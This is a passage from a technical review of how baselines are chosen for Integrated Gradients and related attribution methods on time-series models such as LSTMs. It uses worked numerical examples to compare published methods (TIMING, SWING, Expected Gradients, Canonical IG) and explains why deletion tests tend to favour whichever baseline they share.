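TIMING's advantage over IG is 0.024, little more than one standard error. If both methods ran on the same five data splits, the advantage could be more consistent than the separate standard errors suggest, but checking this would require the difference for each split. Keeping segments rather than single entries accounts for about half of the advantage. When the test replaced deleted values with averages instead of zeros, IG scored 0.172 and TIMING scored 0.177, with standard errors of 0.011.

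The gain varied widely between datasets. On simulated boiler sensors, TIMING scored 1.578 and IG 0.752, while on power readings from two freezers they scored 0.409 and 0.405. On synthetic series with known relevant entries, the two methods found those entries about equally well (precision 0.926 and 0.918, recall 0.434 and 0.433). On the hospital data, the gain was larger with a convolutional network (1.173 against 0.925) than with a Transformer (0.109 against 0.103).

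Jang and colleagues prove that TIMING also does not satisfy completeness. For the product $F = x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), $x_1$ gets an attribution of 3 if both inputs shrink to zero together, and 6 if $x_2$ stays at its real value. If $x_2$ stays at its real value in half of the draws, $x_1$ gets 4.5 on average. By the same calculation, $x_2$ also gets 4.5, so the attributions sum to 9, although the output is only 6 above its value at zero.

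The attributions therefore don't sum to an output difference, and percentages of their total mean little. The analyst also can't use completeness to check whether there are enough steps, and has to repeat the calculation with more draws to see whether the values settle. Jang and colleagues accept these drawbacks in order to examine each input in many contexts.

TIMING still assumes that zero is a sensible value for the entries it shrinks, and that a mixture of real and shrunken segments resembles the training data more than a uniformly shrunken window does. The mixture is numerically closer to the input, but it has abrupt jumps wherever a real segment begins or ends, and a model that is sensitive to sudden changes may not have been trained on windows with so many.

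### Explaining a change in the prediction

Hospitals and other users often rerun a model every hour, and the change in its output may then matter more than the output itself. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sepsis risk of 50%, which is good news if the risk was 90% before and bad news if it was 10%. Their method, SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), divides the change between two predictions among the readings.

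SWING uses the window that ended one step earlier as the baseline, so both ends of the path are real windows and each reading is compared with the previous one in the same channel. This makes it harder to explain the change between two predictions, because each has a different baseline. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.30 at the earlier time and 0.45 at the later time, and the baseline windows give 0.25 and 0.40. Each prediction is 0.05 above its own baseline, so subtracting one difference from the other gives zero, although the risk rose by 0.15.

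Kim and colleagues therefore use both baselines for both predictions and average the results. With the baseline output of 0.25, the calculation is (0.45 − 0.25) − (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.15, and with 0.40 it is (0.45 − 0.40) − (0.30 − 0.40) = 0.15. The baseline output cancels each time, so SWING's attributions sum to the change in the prediction.

The path also differs from that of ordinary IG. When the baseline and the target are several steps apart, SWING goes through every real window between them and blends only neighbouring ones. The daily temperature cycle shows the advantage. Halfway between two windows that are 12 hours apart, the day in one coincides with the night in the other and the cycle vanishes. Halfway between windows one hour apart, 99% of it remains. Completeness survives the detour, because the change in output between two points is the same along any path. For a path γ(α), the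 attribution is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,\frac{d\gamma_{t,d}(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

and for a straight path this is the usual IG formula.

The main tests used an LSTM that predicts from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data whether a patient will die within the next 24 hours. For changes from one hour to the next, SWING scored 23.87 in a deletion test and IG scored 13.42, with standard errors of at most 0.16. The test may have favored SWING because it replaced each deleted reading with an earlier one, much as SWING's baseline does.

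Kim and colleagues also varied the baseline on the LSTM, for changes over 24 hours, in one of the few experiments of this kind on a recurrent model. If a ranking is good, deleting the 50 highest-ranked readings in the test should have a large effect, and deleting the 50 lowest-ranked ones should have a small effect.

| Version | Effect of deleting the highest-ranked (higher is better) | Effect of deleting the lowest-ranked (lower is better) |
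|---|---|---|
| Baseline one step earlier (SWING) | 41.07 | 60.29 |
| Three steps earlier | 42.00 | 68.53 |
| Ten steps earlier | 41.02 | 76.55 |
| One step earlier, each prediction compared only with its own baseline | 55.01 | 71.01 |
| No earlier-window baseline, no route through real windows | 45.82 | 104.05 |

Moving the earlier window from one to ten steps back hardly changed how well the method found the most influential readings. The version that compares each prediction only with its own baseline found them best, although its attributions do not generally sum to the change in the prediction. SWING best identified the readings that made little difference. Kim and colleagues consider the one-step baseline the best compromise, which is reasonable, but the results do not show that a recent real window is better for every purpose.

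SWING assumes that the analyst wants to explain a change and that the preceding window is a fair comparison. On the path between two neighbouring windows, a reading equal to its predecessor receives no attribution. This is useful when the hospital's software has filled a gap by repeating the last measurement, but less so when a patient's blood pressure has been dangerously low and constant for two days. The low pressure may explain most of the patient's risk, even though it doesn't explain the latest change in that risk.

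### Lining up a resting heartbeat

Blending two windows also causes trouble when their heartbeats occur at different moments. Halfway along the path, the signal has two spikes of half the normal height, a rhythm that neither recording contains. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* deals with this by shifting the resting recording in time before using it as the baseline.

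The researchers estimate the length of one resting heartbeat from the average interval between spikes. They then shift the resting recording by each possible number of samples within that length, wrapping the end round to the start. For each shift, they multiply the resting and target signals sample by sample and add up the products. They use the shifted recording with the largest sum as the baseline.

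They applied the method to 54 people who performed seven activities, from sitting to running, while a wireless device recorded their heart signals 512 times a second. The baseline came from the sitting recording. A convolutional network recognised the activity with 98.5% accuracy. The attributions were concentrated around the P wave and the T wave, which follows each main spike, and were consistently low at the spikes.

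Getnet and colleagues attribute the low scores to the spikes' robustness to exercise, which gives them small gradients. The alignment may also lower the scores. Tall spikes dominate the sum of products, so the chosen shift tends to place one spike on top of another, and where two similar spikes overlap there is little difference to attribute. The paper reports no measured comparison with a zero baseline that could distinguish between the two explanations.

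The design assumes that a single shift can line up the whole window, which requires similar heart rates. If a person's heart beats 75 times a minute at rest and 150 times while running, the resting spikes can coincide with only every other running spike. A shift doesn't change the speed of the rhythm, so a baseline for running would also have to be compressed in time. Compression would hide the faster heart rate, which is probably one of the most useful signs that the person is running.

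## Baselines drawn from data or chosen by the model's prediction

Constant and smoothed baselines are artificial windows that may be unlike anything in the training data. An analyst can instead use real windows from that data. Any single real window carries information of its own, so analysts usually compute IG against many of them and average the results.

### Expected Gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this average Expected Gradients. Write IG(x; x′) for the attributions of x with the baseline x′. With n training inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$,

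$$\mathrm{EG}_{t,d}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}\big(x;\, x^{(i)}\big).$$

A reference distribution is a set of weighted baselines. Here the baselines are the training inputs, all with equal weight. Completeness holds for each baseline, so the averaged attributions sum to F(x) minus the model's average prediction over the training inputs. If a river model predicts 5 mm of discharge today and 2 mm on average, the attributions sum to 3 mm.

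The choice of reference distribution changes what the attributions explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes this point about Gradient SHAP, a closely related method. If the only baseline is the input to an earlier forecast run, the attributions explain the change between the two runs. With a broader set of baselines, they explain the difference between the new forecast and an average one.

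In practice, software repeatedly picks a random training input x′ and a random point on the path from x′ to x, multiplies the gradient at that point by x − x′, and averages the products. This avoids running IG in full for every training input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that the method converges more slowly than ordinary IG with the same number of samples.

With a constant baseline, any input equal to the constant gets zero attribution. Erion and colleagues wanted to fix this by averaging attributions over baselines drawn from real inputs, but this works only if the model is nonlinear. In a linear model, the average of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ over all baselines is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its training mean, so a reading equal to that mean still gets zero attribution.

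### Drawing whole windows

For a sequence, the analyst could draw each time step separately from the training data or draw whole windows. The three-step model from earlier, with the squared output and the input (4, 8, 6), illustrates the difference. Suppose its training data contain two equally common windows, (2, 2, 2) and (10, 10, 10). Every reference in the table averages 6 at each step.

| Reference | Attributions for steps 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
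|---|---|---|
| Whole windows | −17.75, 7.5, −28 | −38.25 |
| Each step drawn separately | −11.75, 17.5, −16 | −10.25 |
| The mean window (6, 6, 6) | −10.75, 21.5, 0 | 10.75 |

In the real windows, high values occur together, so the last hidden state is either 3.5 or 17.5. Drawing each step separately mixes high and low values, which partly offset each other in the state. This more than doubles the attribution of step 2, although the values at each step are equally common in both cases. The value at step 3 equals the mean, but its attribution with whole windows is −28, the average of 58 against the low window and −114 against the high one.

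In a river model, drawing each day separately could put a July day between two January days. Snow would never build up, and the LSTM would pass through states that no real year produces. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses the same problem for images, where independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, and suggests that this may be why some attribution maps look smooth. A smooth map over time could also result from how the analyst drew the baselines.

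Even when the baselines are whole windows, their season still has to be chosen. If the input ends on 15 May and the reference windows end on random dates, the attributions explain why the forecast differs from the average over the year, and many interpolation paths blend a winter with a summer. If the reference windows all end on 15 May in other years, the attributions explain why the forecast differs from the average for that date. Unlike the calendar mean, these windows contain real storms and dry spells.

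Matching the season also reduces the number of windows. Thirty years of records contain only 30 windows that end on 15 May. Allowing a week on either side gives 450, but windows from the same year share nearly all their days, so together they provide much less information than 450 independent windows would.

The same applies to the phase of a daily cycle. Suppose the temperature always peaks at 15:00, 5 °C above the daily average, and the model is linear. If the reference windows start at random hours, the 15:00 reading is compared with the daily average, and its attribution includes the full 5 °C. If they start at the same hour as the input, the reading is compared with other 15:00 readings, and its attribution includes none of the 5 °C. An analyst who draws windows at random from hourly data without recording the starting hour chooses between these comparisons unintentionally.

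### Choosing baselines by their prediction

Expected Gradients weights all training inputs equally, even those that barely resemble the input being explained. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises this and weights the baselines separately for each input. The drawback is that explanations of different windows no longer share a reference, because by completeness the attributions sum to F(x) minus a weighted average of the baselines' outputs, and this average changes from input to input.

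In the self-published paper *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) bases the weights on the model's predictions instead. He asks why the model predicts $F(x)$ rather than a neutral prediction, $f_0$, the prediction it would make without any information about the case. For regression, $f_0$ is the mean outcome. For classification, it is the class frequencies converted to logits.

Many different inputs can produce the neutral prediction. Average discharge may follow moderate rain in autumn or a little melting snow in spring. Hentschel uses all of these inputs as baselines, in proportion to how often they occur in the data:

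$$\mathrm{CIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{IG}(x; X')\;\big|\;F(X') = f_0\,\big].$$

Hardly any training input has a prediction of exactly $f_0$, so the method weights each one by how close it comes:

$$q_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{F(x^{(i)}) - f_0}{\tau}\right)^{2}\right).$$

The bandwidth τ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Hentschel suggests setting τ to a low percentile, such as the fifth, of the absolute gaps between the predictions and $f_0$. A final step changes the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly $f_0$.

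Suppose $f_0$ is 2 mm, τ is 0.2 mm, and four training windows have predictions of 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 5 mm. Their initial weights are 46%, 46%, 7% and practically zero, which gives an average prediction of 2.03 mm. The correction changes the weights to 55%, 42%, 3% and zero, which brings the average to 2 mm. If all the model's predictions were above 2 mm, no weights could bring the average down to 2 mm. Hentschel would take that as a sign of poor calibration or of a shift in the data.

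### The same total, divided differently

Any reference distribution with an average prediction of $f_0$ gives attributions that sum to F(x) − $f_0$. Expected Gradients meets this condition too if the model's average prediction equals the mean outcome. The division among the inputs can still differ, as one of Hentschel's examples shows. The function is $F = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and both inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is only 1. His formulas give these attributions for the input (3, 0.2), where the output is 4.2:

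| Reference | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| All inputs (Expected Gradients) | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Neutral inputs | 2.44 | −0.24 | 2.2 |

The average of $x_2$ is 0 over all inputs but about 0.44 over the neutral ones. A value of 0.2 is above the first average and below the second, so its attribution changes sign when the baseline switches between them, although the total attribution stays the same.

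Hentschel also tested the method on small images of handwritten digits and on house prices in Ames, Iowa. For the digits, he ranked pixels by their average importance over 540 test images. The results for Expected Gradients and neutral baselines had a correlation of 0.989, compared with about 0.75 for a black baseline and neutral baselines. For single images, however, Expected Gradients and neutral baselines agreed on the most important pixel only 55% of the time. For the houses, the correlation was 0.996, but the most important feature differed for roughly one in six to one in five houses. Attributions for 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with 123 neutral baselines and 18.7 seconds with 1,000 random ones.

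These tests measure how much the methods differ but don't show which is better, because Hentschel treats any departure from his own method as bias. He used feedforward networks for the digits and a neural network on tabular data for the houses, so the results also don't show how much baseline choice matters in an LSTM.

A further difficulty is that windows with the same prediction can leave a recurrent model in very different hidden states. In the earlier example, where the output was the product of a gate and stored snow, a cold, snowy baseline and a warm, bare one both had an output of zero. But the whole change in output was attributed to the gate under the first baseline and to the snow under the second. If 80% of the reference windows are cold and snowy and 20% are warm and bare, the gate gets 8 of the 10 units and the snow gets 2, so the attributions depend on the local climate as well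 as on the model.

### Whether the neutral question is canonical

Hentschel calls his question canonical because, in his view, every other baseline adds information to the benchmark. If a user asks why a prediction differs from the mean outcome, the attributions should sum to F(x) − $f_0$. Expected Gradients can reach that total with baselines whose predictions are neutral only on average, so the question does not require each baseline to be neutral. Individually neutral baselines still have an advantage, because the attributions from each one sum to the same total.

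The neutral prediction also depends on the model's loss function. Hentschel defines it as the best constant prediction under that loss, which is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. A few floods can raise a river's mean discharge well above its median, so two models of the same river could have different neutral predictions if one was trained with squared error and the other with absolute error.

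For classifiers, *FRInGe* reports a rival view, in which an input without information gives every class the same probability. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) likewise presents a maximum-entropy baseline as the one that matches the original idea of an uninformative input. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients die and the model predicts a 20% risk of death for one patient. Logit attributions from a baseline with a predicted risk of 5% sum to +1.56 and explain why this patient's risk is above the hospital's rate, while those from a baseline with a predicted risk of 50% sum to −1.39 and explain why the model predicts survival.

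Users often have questions other than the neutral one. A hydrologist may want to know why this May's forecast is higher than in a normal May, and the right reference is then other Mays. Hentschel accepts this and gives similar examples, such as comparing a rejected loan application with accepted ones. He calls these questions contextual. His companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), also argues that the question should determine the reference. That principle is sound, but it is not a reason to put the neutral question ahead of the hydrologist's.

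### A healthy version of the same patient

A doctor may want to know what separates a patient's scan from a healthy one. For this comparison, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses a generated counterfactual as the baseline, which is a version of the same scan without the disease. The paper requires the counterfactual to have a neutral score for the disease, to be medically plausible and to stay close to the original.

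One of their datasets contains pressure maps of the oesophagus during swallowing, in which some disorders appear as missing pressure. A zero baseline therefore has the same weakness for these maps as it does for the absent P wave in an ECG.

Two methods generated the counterfactuals. One compresses the scan into a short code, changes the code until the classifier is 99% confident that the decoded scan is healthy, and uses that scan as the baseline. The other adds noise to the scan, then removes the noise with a diffusion model that steers the result towards healthy scans. The classifier was a Swin Transformer, which is not recurrent. The table gives the share of attribution that falls outside the region marked as diseased (lower is better).

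| Baseline | Swallowing pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| 50 random training scans | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 random healthy scans | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Counterfactual from compressed code | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Counterfactual from diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The counterfactuals did best overall, although a blurred scan did about as well on the X-rays. Real healthy scans did little better than random ones, which suggests that resemblance to the individual patient matters. At least 60% of the attribution still fell outside the marked region in every case.

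Part of the improvement comes from the difference x − x′. Per pixel, the generators changed the diseased region 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as the rest of the scan, which raises attribution there whatever the gradients are. But 87% to 97% of the total raw difference lay outside the region, so the gradients must also have filtered out many changes that did not affect the classifier.

The counterfactuals from the compressed code also fail to meet the requirement of a neutral score. The model is 99% confident that the scan is healthy, so the attributions explain the difference from a firm healthy diagnosis. Many doctors may find that comparison more useful, but it is not the one that Geiger and colleagues define.

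For a hospital LSTM, the equivalent baseline would be a generated 48-hour record of the same patient recovering. The generator would have to keep the hours consistent with one another. If it removes a fever at hour 10, it should also remove the fever's effects at hour 20. Anything the generator leaves unchanged, such as the patient's age, would get zero attribution even if it made the disease more dangerous.

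### The nearest point on the decision boundary

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the baseline for a two-class model should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of one half. Under this proposal, the baseline is the boundary point closest to the input that is also within the range of the data.

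Their search algorithm starts at the input and steps towards a randomly chosen training example of the other class, taking larger steps when the prediction is further from one half. If the prediction crosses the boundary, the next step goes towards an example of the first class. The search continues in this way until the prediction is close enough to one half. Repeated searches give a set of boundary points, and the analyst takes the one nearest the input.

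Morasso and colleagues tested the rule on four synthetic datasets, three with two or three features and one with simulated brain images, using feedforward and convolutional networks. On the two datasets with two features, the search found the same boundary as an exact method. With the nearest boundary point as the baseline, all the attributions were positive, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. They consider this an advantage of the nearest point because a path from a distant baseline can cross the boundary several times.

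The positive signs follow from geometry, so they are not evidence that the baseline is right. The shortest line from the boundary to the input runs in the direction of the gradient at the boundary, so each feature's difference from the baseline has the same sign as its gradient. The product of the two is positive as long as the gradient keeps its direction.

When the baseline is the nearest point on the decision boundary, a linear classifier's attributions are split between the features in the same proportions for every input. Take the logit $2x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs (5, 0) and (0, 10), which both have a logit of 10. Their nearest boundary points are (1, −2) and (−4, 8), and both inputs get attributions of 8 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. The shares are always 80% and 20%, whichever feature produced the high score. A zero baseline would give attributions of (10, 0) and (0, 10), which at least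 distinguish the two inputs.

Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the gradients and the differences from the baseline separately to recover the direction of each effect. The nearest boundary point also depends on each channel's units, such as metres or millimetres, so the analyst has to fix the scaling first. Ordinary distance between sequences also ignores time, so a window with small changes scattered over many steps can be closer than a realistic one.

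### What an average hides

Averaging over baselines still requires choosing which baselines to include and how to weight them. For example, an analyst of the three-step model might give equal weight to the zero baseline and the trailing average, (4, 6, 7).

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 11 | 44 | 66 | 121 |
| Trailing average | 0 | 22 | −22 | 0 |
| Average of the two sets of attributions | 5.5 | 33 | 22 | 60.5 |
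| IG from the averaged baseline, (2, 3, 3.5) | 8.25 | 41.25 | 41.25 | 90.75 |

The attribution for step 3 is 66 with one baseline and −22 with the other. Their average, 22, looks like a moderate positive contribution, which matches neither result. For step 2, both attributions are positive, and their average of 33 is a fair summary.

Averaging the baselines first gives yet another result. The output at the averaged baseline, (2, 3, 3.5), is 30.25, while the average of the two baseline outputs is 60.5, so the attribution totals also differ. Hentschel similarly notes that the average of neutral inputs is generally not neutral in a nonlinear model. An analyst who reports averaged attributions therefore has to state which of the two calculations produced them.

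Analysts who average attributions over several baselines should also report how much the attributions vary across them. With two or three baselines, they can list the attributions for each. With hundreds, they can give each attribution's standard deviation or a range of percentiles, along with the share of baselines for which it is positive.

This spread is different from sampling error, which arises when the analyst estimates an average from random draws. In the example, both baselines enter the calculation with exact weights, so there is no sampling error, yet the standard deviation for step 3 is 44. If the analyst instead drew one of the two baselines at random 100 times, the standard error of the average would be 4.4. With 10,000 draws it would fall to 0.44, but the spread would still be 44. Readers of a report that gave only "22 ± 0.44" would know the average precisely but could not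 tell that neither baseline gives a value near it.

The result also depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after averaging. For step 3, the absolute value of the average attribution is 22, but the average of the absolute attributions, 66 and 22, is 44. Hentschel takes the absolute value after averaging and warns that this overstates importance when there are too few draws, because random errors no longer cancel once the signs are gone.

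Attributions usually vary less across baselines when the reference distribution is narrower. In Hentschel's example with the squared term, the variance across baselines was 7 for all inputs and 1.83 for neutral ones, so Expected Gradients would need almost four times as many draws from all inputs to reach the same precision. The variance is smaller for neutral inputs because they exclude baselines whose predictions are far from neutral. It measures how much the attributions vary among neutral baselines, but not how much they would change if the analyst used another season or a healthy patient as the reference.

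## Whether tests can show which baseline is right

An analyst with several candidate baselines would like an experiment to choose between them. The usual experiment is a deletion test, the kind of test behind most of the scores for TIMING and SWING. It works as follows:

1. Rank the entries of the window by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked entry with another value and run the model again.
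3. Replace the next entry as well, and continue down the ranking, recording the output each time.
4. Add up the recorded outputs.

A good ranking makes the output fall early, which gives a low total. An insertion test instead starts from a window of replacement values and restores the real readings, highest-ranked first, so a good ranking gives a high total.

A recurrent model needs a value at every time step in the window, so in step 2 the analyst has to replace the removed reading with some number. This number represents the absence of the reading, as the baseline does in IG, so testing baselines this way also requires choosing a baseline.

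### Each baseline wins its own test

The three-step model with the squared output shows the circularity. For the window (4, 8, 6), the zero baseline ranks the steps 3, 2, 1, the window mean ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the trailing average ranks them 2, 1, 3. The table gives the deletion total for each ranking with each replacement value (lower is better).

| Replacement value | Ranking from zero baseline | Ranking from window mean | Ranking from trailing average |
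|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 50 | 85 |
| Window mean | 331.25 | 310.25 | 320.5 |
| Trailing average | 386 | 342 | 321 |

In the first cell, for example, the outputs after each replacement are 25, 1 and 0. Each ranking scores better than the others when the replacement value is the baseline that produced that ranking.

This happens because replacing step t with the value $r_t$ lowers the last state by $c_t(x_t - r_t)$, the same quantity that IG with the baseline r uses to rank the steps. The totals in different rows are not comparable either. Zeros give the lowest totals because they are furthest from the readings, and that distance does not show whether zero is the right reference.

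Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a version of this for linear models, $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. With zero as the replacement value, deleting input i lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. The first deleted input stays deleted in all d recorded outputs, the second in d − 1 of them, and so on, so the total is

$$d\,F(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\, w_{u_k} x_{u_k},$$

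where $u_k$ is the k-th input in the ranking. The total is lowest when the largest products come first, because they then get the largest multipliers. IG with a zero baseline attributes exactly $w_i x_i$ to each input, so no ranking can beat it. Input × Gradient gives the same ranking and ties with it. If the replacement value is r instead of zero, the product becomes $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and the winner is IG with the baseline r.

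The proof also covers a test that adds random noise to an input instead of replacing it. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a mean of one half, so it changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the value of $x_i$. The average result therefore depends only on the slopes $w_i$, and Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are optimal for this test.

However, the published proof seems to have the direction wrong. The earlier model predicts discharge as 0.2 times the rain plus 0.1 times the temperature, and its output is 2.4. Adding noise to rain raises the output by 0.10, and adding it to temperature raises the output by 0.05. Starting with rain, which has the larger slope, gives a total of 2.50 + 2.55 = 5.05, while starting with temperature gives 2.45 + 2.55 = 5.00. The lowest total therefore requires adding noise to the inputs with the smallest slopes first. The main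 point still holds, because the best ranking depends only on the slopes and IG has no advantage. If the noise were centred on zero, the average output of a linear model would not change, and the test could not distinguish any two rankings.

In an LSTM, the gates make the effect of replacing one input depend on the other replacements, so a baseline is no longer guaranteed to score best on a test that replaces inputs with its own values. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this tendency remains in a trained network.

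### Removing information without leaving the data

On image classifiers, the tendency is strong enough to change which method looks best. Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs. The methods' ranking depended heavily on how they replaced the deleted pixels, such as with zeros, means, noise, local averages or shuffled pixels.

The insertion test ranked methods more consistently across replacement values, but 80% of its score accumulated while the images were still far from the training data. A method can score well then by quickly bringing the image back to something the network recognises, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that a test measures what the model relies on.

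They compared the schemes on two properties. The first was how much information a scheme removes, measured by the fall in the network's logits. The second was how far it moves the image from the training data, measured by the distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal features. Schemes that removed more information generally moved the images further away. They also proposed their own baseline, an image optimised until the inputs to the network's last layer are zero. It achieved a better compromise between the two properties, and it looked different for every network.

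The equivalent for an LSTM would be an input window that brings the last hidden state to zero, so that the output layer returns only its bias. Such a window might not resemble real weather or patient data, and a hydrologist would find it hard to say what the forecast was being compared with.

Realistic replacements can also mislead, because they can restore the information that was deleted. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model that fills in the deleted background will add more snow, so the output hardly changes and the background seems unimportant. Similarly, if a river model relies on the season, replacing January temperatures with typical January temperatures leaves the seasonal information in the window.

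### Changes that cancel

Deleting many entries at once can also mislead, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose four readings contribute +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1 to a predicted probability. Deleting the two largest in magnitude leaves the prediction unchanged, while deleting the two smallest changes it by 0.2. A test that measures only the overall change would give a better score to a ranking that wrongly put the two smallest first.

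Jang and colleagues designed the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) to avoid this. It deletes entries one at a time in order of absolute attribution and adds up the size of every change:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1 .$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the window without its k highest-ranked entries, F is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. A higher score is better. If we count only one probability in the example, the two largest readings now score 0.6 and the two smallest score 0.2.

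On the hospital data, the choice of test changed which of two rankings of the same IG attributions did better. Deleting 10% of the readings at once left 85.5% of the predicted classes unchanged when readings were ranked by signed attribution, and 97.4% when they were ranked by absolute value. The signed ranking did better on this test because it deletes readings that all push the prediction the same way. With CPD, the absolute ranking did better, scoring 0.342 against 0.248 for the signed ranking.

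CPD has the opposite weakness. A ranking that makes the prediction swing from 0.5 to 0.1, back to 0.5 and down to 0.1 again gets credit for all three movements. Jang and colleagues warn that deliberately alternating positive and negative entries would inflate the score.

CPD also needs a replacement value for deleted readings. In one experiment, 10% of the readings were deleted from the input windows of a single-layer GRU that predicts death in hospital, and replaced once with averages and once with zeros. GradSHAP (Gradient SHAP, introduced earlier) was a comparison method. The table gives CPD with standard errors over five repetitions.

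| Method | Replaced with averages | Replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.243 ± 0.015 | 0.549 ± 0.039 |
| GradSHAP | 0.250 ± 0.015 | 0.522 ± 0.038 |
| TIMING | 0.250 ± 0.015 | 0.597 ± 0.037 |

With two classes, the score counts every change twice, so IG's scores correspond to a total change in the predicted risk of death of about 0.12 when values are replaced with averages and 0.27 when they are replaced with zeros. The replacement value affects the score far more than the attribution method does.

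IG does better than GradSHAP when the replacement matches IG's baseline and worse otherwise. The linear result predicts this direction, but the gaps of 0.027 and 0.007 are smaller than the standard errors. TIMING, which also shrinks readings towards zero, leads IG by 0.048 when the replacements are zeros and by only 0.007 when they are averages.

Results from the other five datasets are mixed. On the boiler data, TIMING's lead over IG remains large with averages (1.259 against 0.759), so a shared zero cannot explain all of it. On the physical activity recordings, IG beats GradSHAP with both replacements. On two single-channel datasets, Wafer and Freezer, averages and zeros give identical results, probably because the data are standardised and the average is zero. The hospital data thus provide the only reversal between IG and GradSHAP, and it is statistically weak.

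### Replacement values that resemble one class

A replacement value can also favour one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested this on two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, with four single-channel datasets. They replaced up to half of each series in steps of 2%, once starting with the highest-ranked readings and once with the lowest-ranked. Their score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the average gap between the two curves of predicted probability. A positive score means the highly ranked readings mattered more.

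With ResNet on the Wafer data, IG scored 0.198 with a trailing average as the replacement, 0.064 with zero and −0.105 with random noise. An analyst who ran only the noise test would conclude that IG had reversed the order of importance. GradSHAP scored lower than IG with the trailing average (0.172) but higher with noise (0.084), so which method scores better also depends on the replacement.

Baer and colleagues check whether a score holds for every class by subtracting a penalty from the overall average. For two classes with average scores $S_0$ and $S_1$, the penalty is $\tfrac12|S_1 - S_0|$. If both classes have equal weight, the result is the lower of the two class scores. For InceptionTime on the FordA dataset, the penalty reduced IG's score with zero replacement from 0.173 to 0.000, so one class must have scored about 0.35 and the other about zero.

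They suggest that the network has learned to associate certain replacement values with one class. If the network classifies a window of zeros as class 0, inserting zeros into a class 0 series doesn't change the prediction, no matter how good the ranking is. The airfoil network, which assigned every all-zero window to a single class, would have this problem. For some data, there may be a simpler explanation. If class 0 means there is no fault, the series may contain no signal whose deletion could change the prediction.

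The average score in a deletion test depends on how many examples of each class the test contains. An analyst can run the model beforehand on a window made up entirely of replacement values, and the test is likely to be uninformative for whichever class the model predicts.

### Judging a baseline by the channels it selects

One way to avoid this circularity is to judge attributions without replacing readings. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use attributions to decide which channels or stretches of time to keep. They then train new classifiers on the reduced data, which contains no replacement values, and measure the classifiers' accuracy.

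They compared two baselines, which they call backgrounds. The first is all zeros. The second averages the training series within each class, then across classes. If the classes are equally large, this is the training mean for each channel at each time step. They computed attributions with feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time, and with sampled Shapley values. They did not use IG, because their convolutional classifier, Hydra, does not work with gradient-based methods.

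The synthetic data had 40 channels, of which 20 contained information about the class.

| Attribution method and baseline | Informative channels kept | Uninformative channels kept | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, class averages | 19 | 0 | 73.5% |
| Ablation, zeros | 4 | 0 | 58.6% |
| Shapley, class averages | 9 | 0 | 65.8% |
| Shapley, zeros | 2 | 0 | 55.5% |

The experiment tests the baseline together with a separate rule that cuts the ranking where the scores level off. With the zero baseline, the rule cut the list after four channels, all of them informative. The zero baseline may therefore have ranked all 20 informative channels first and still done worse than the class averages.

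On four real datasets, the better baseline depended on the attribution method. Zeros had higher mean accuracy than class averages with ablation (68.9% vs. 66.5%), but lower with Shapley values (66.6% vs. 69.2%). For selecting stretches of time in long series, class averages did better with both methods.

Serramazza and colleagues show that attributions from a given baseline can succeed or fail at choosing channels for retraining, which is a legitimate task. However, success depends on what information the chosen channels give new classifiers across a whole dataset. Suppose two temperature sensors carry the same signal and a river LSTM uses only the first. Retraining with only the second would work just as well, but selecting it would misidentify the sensor the LSTM uses.

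### Data with a known recipe

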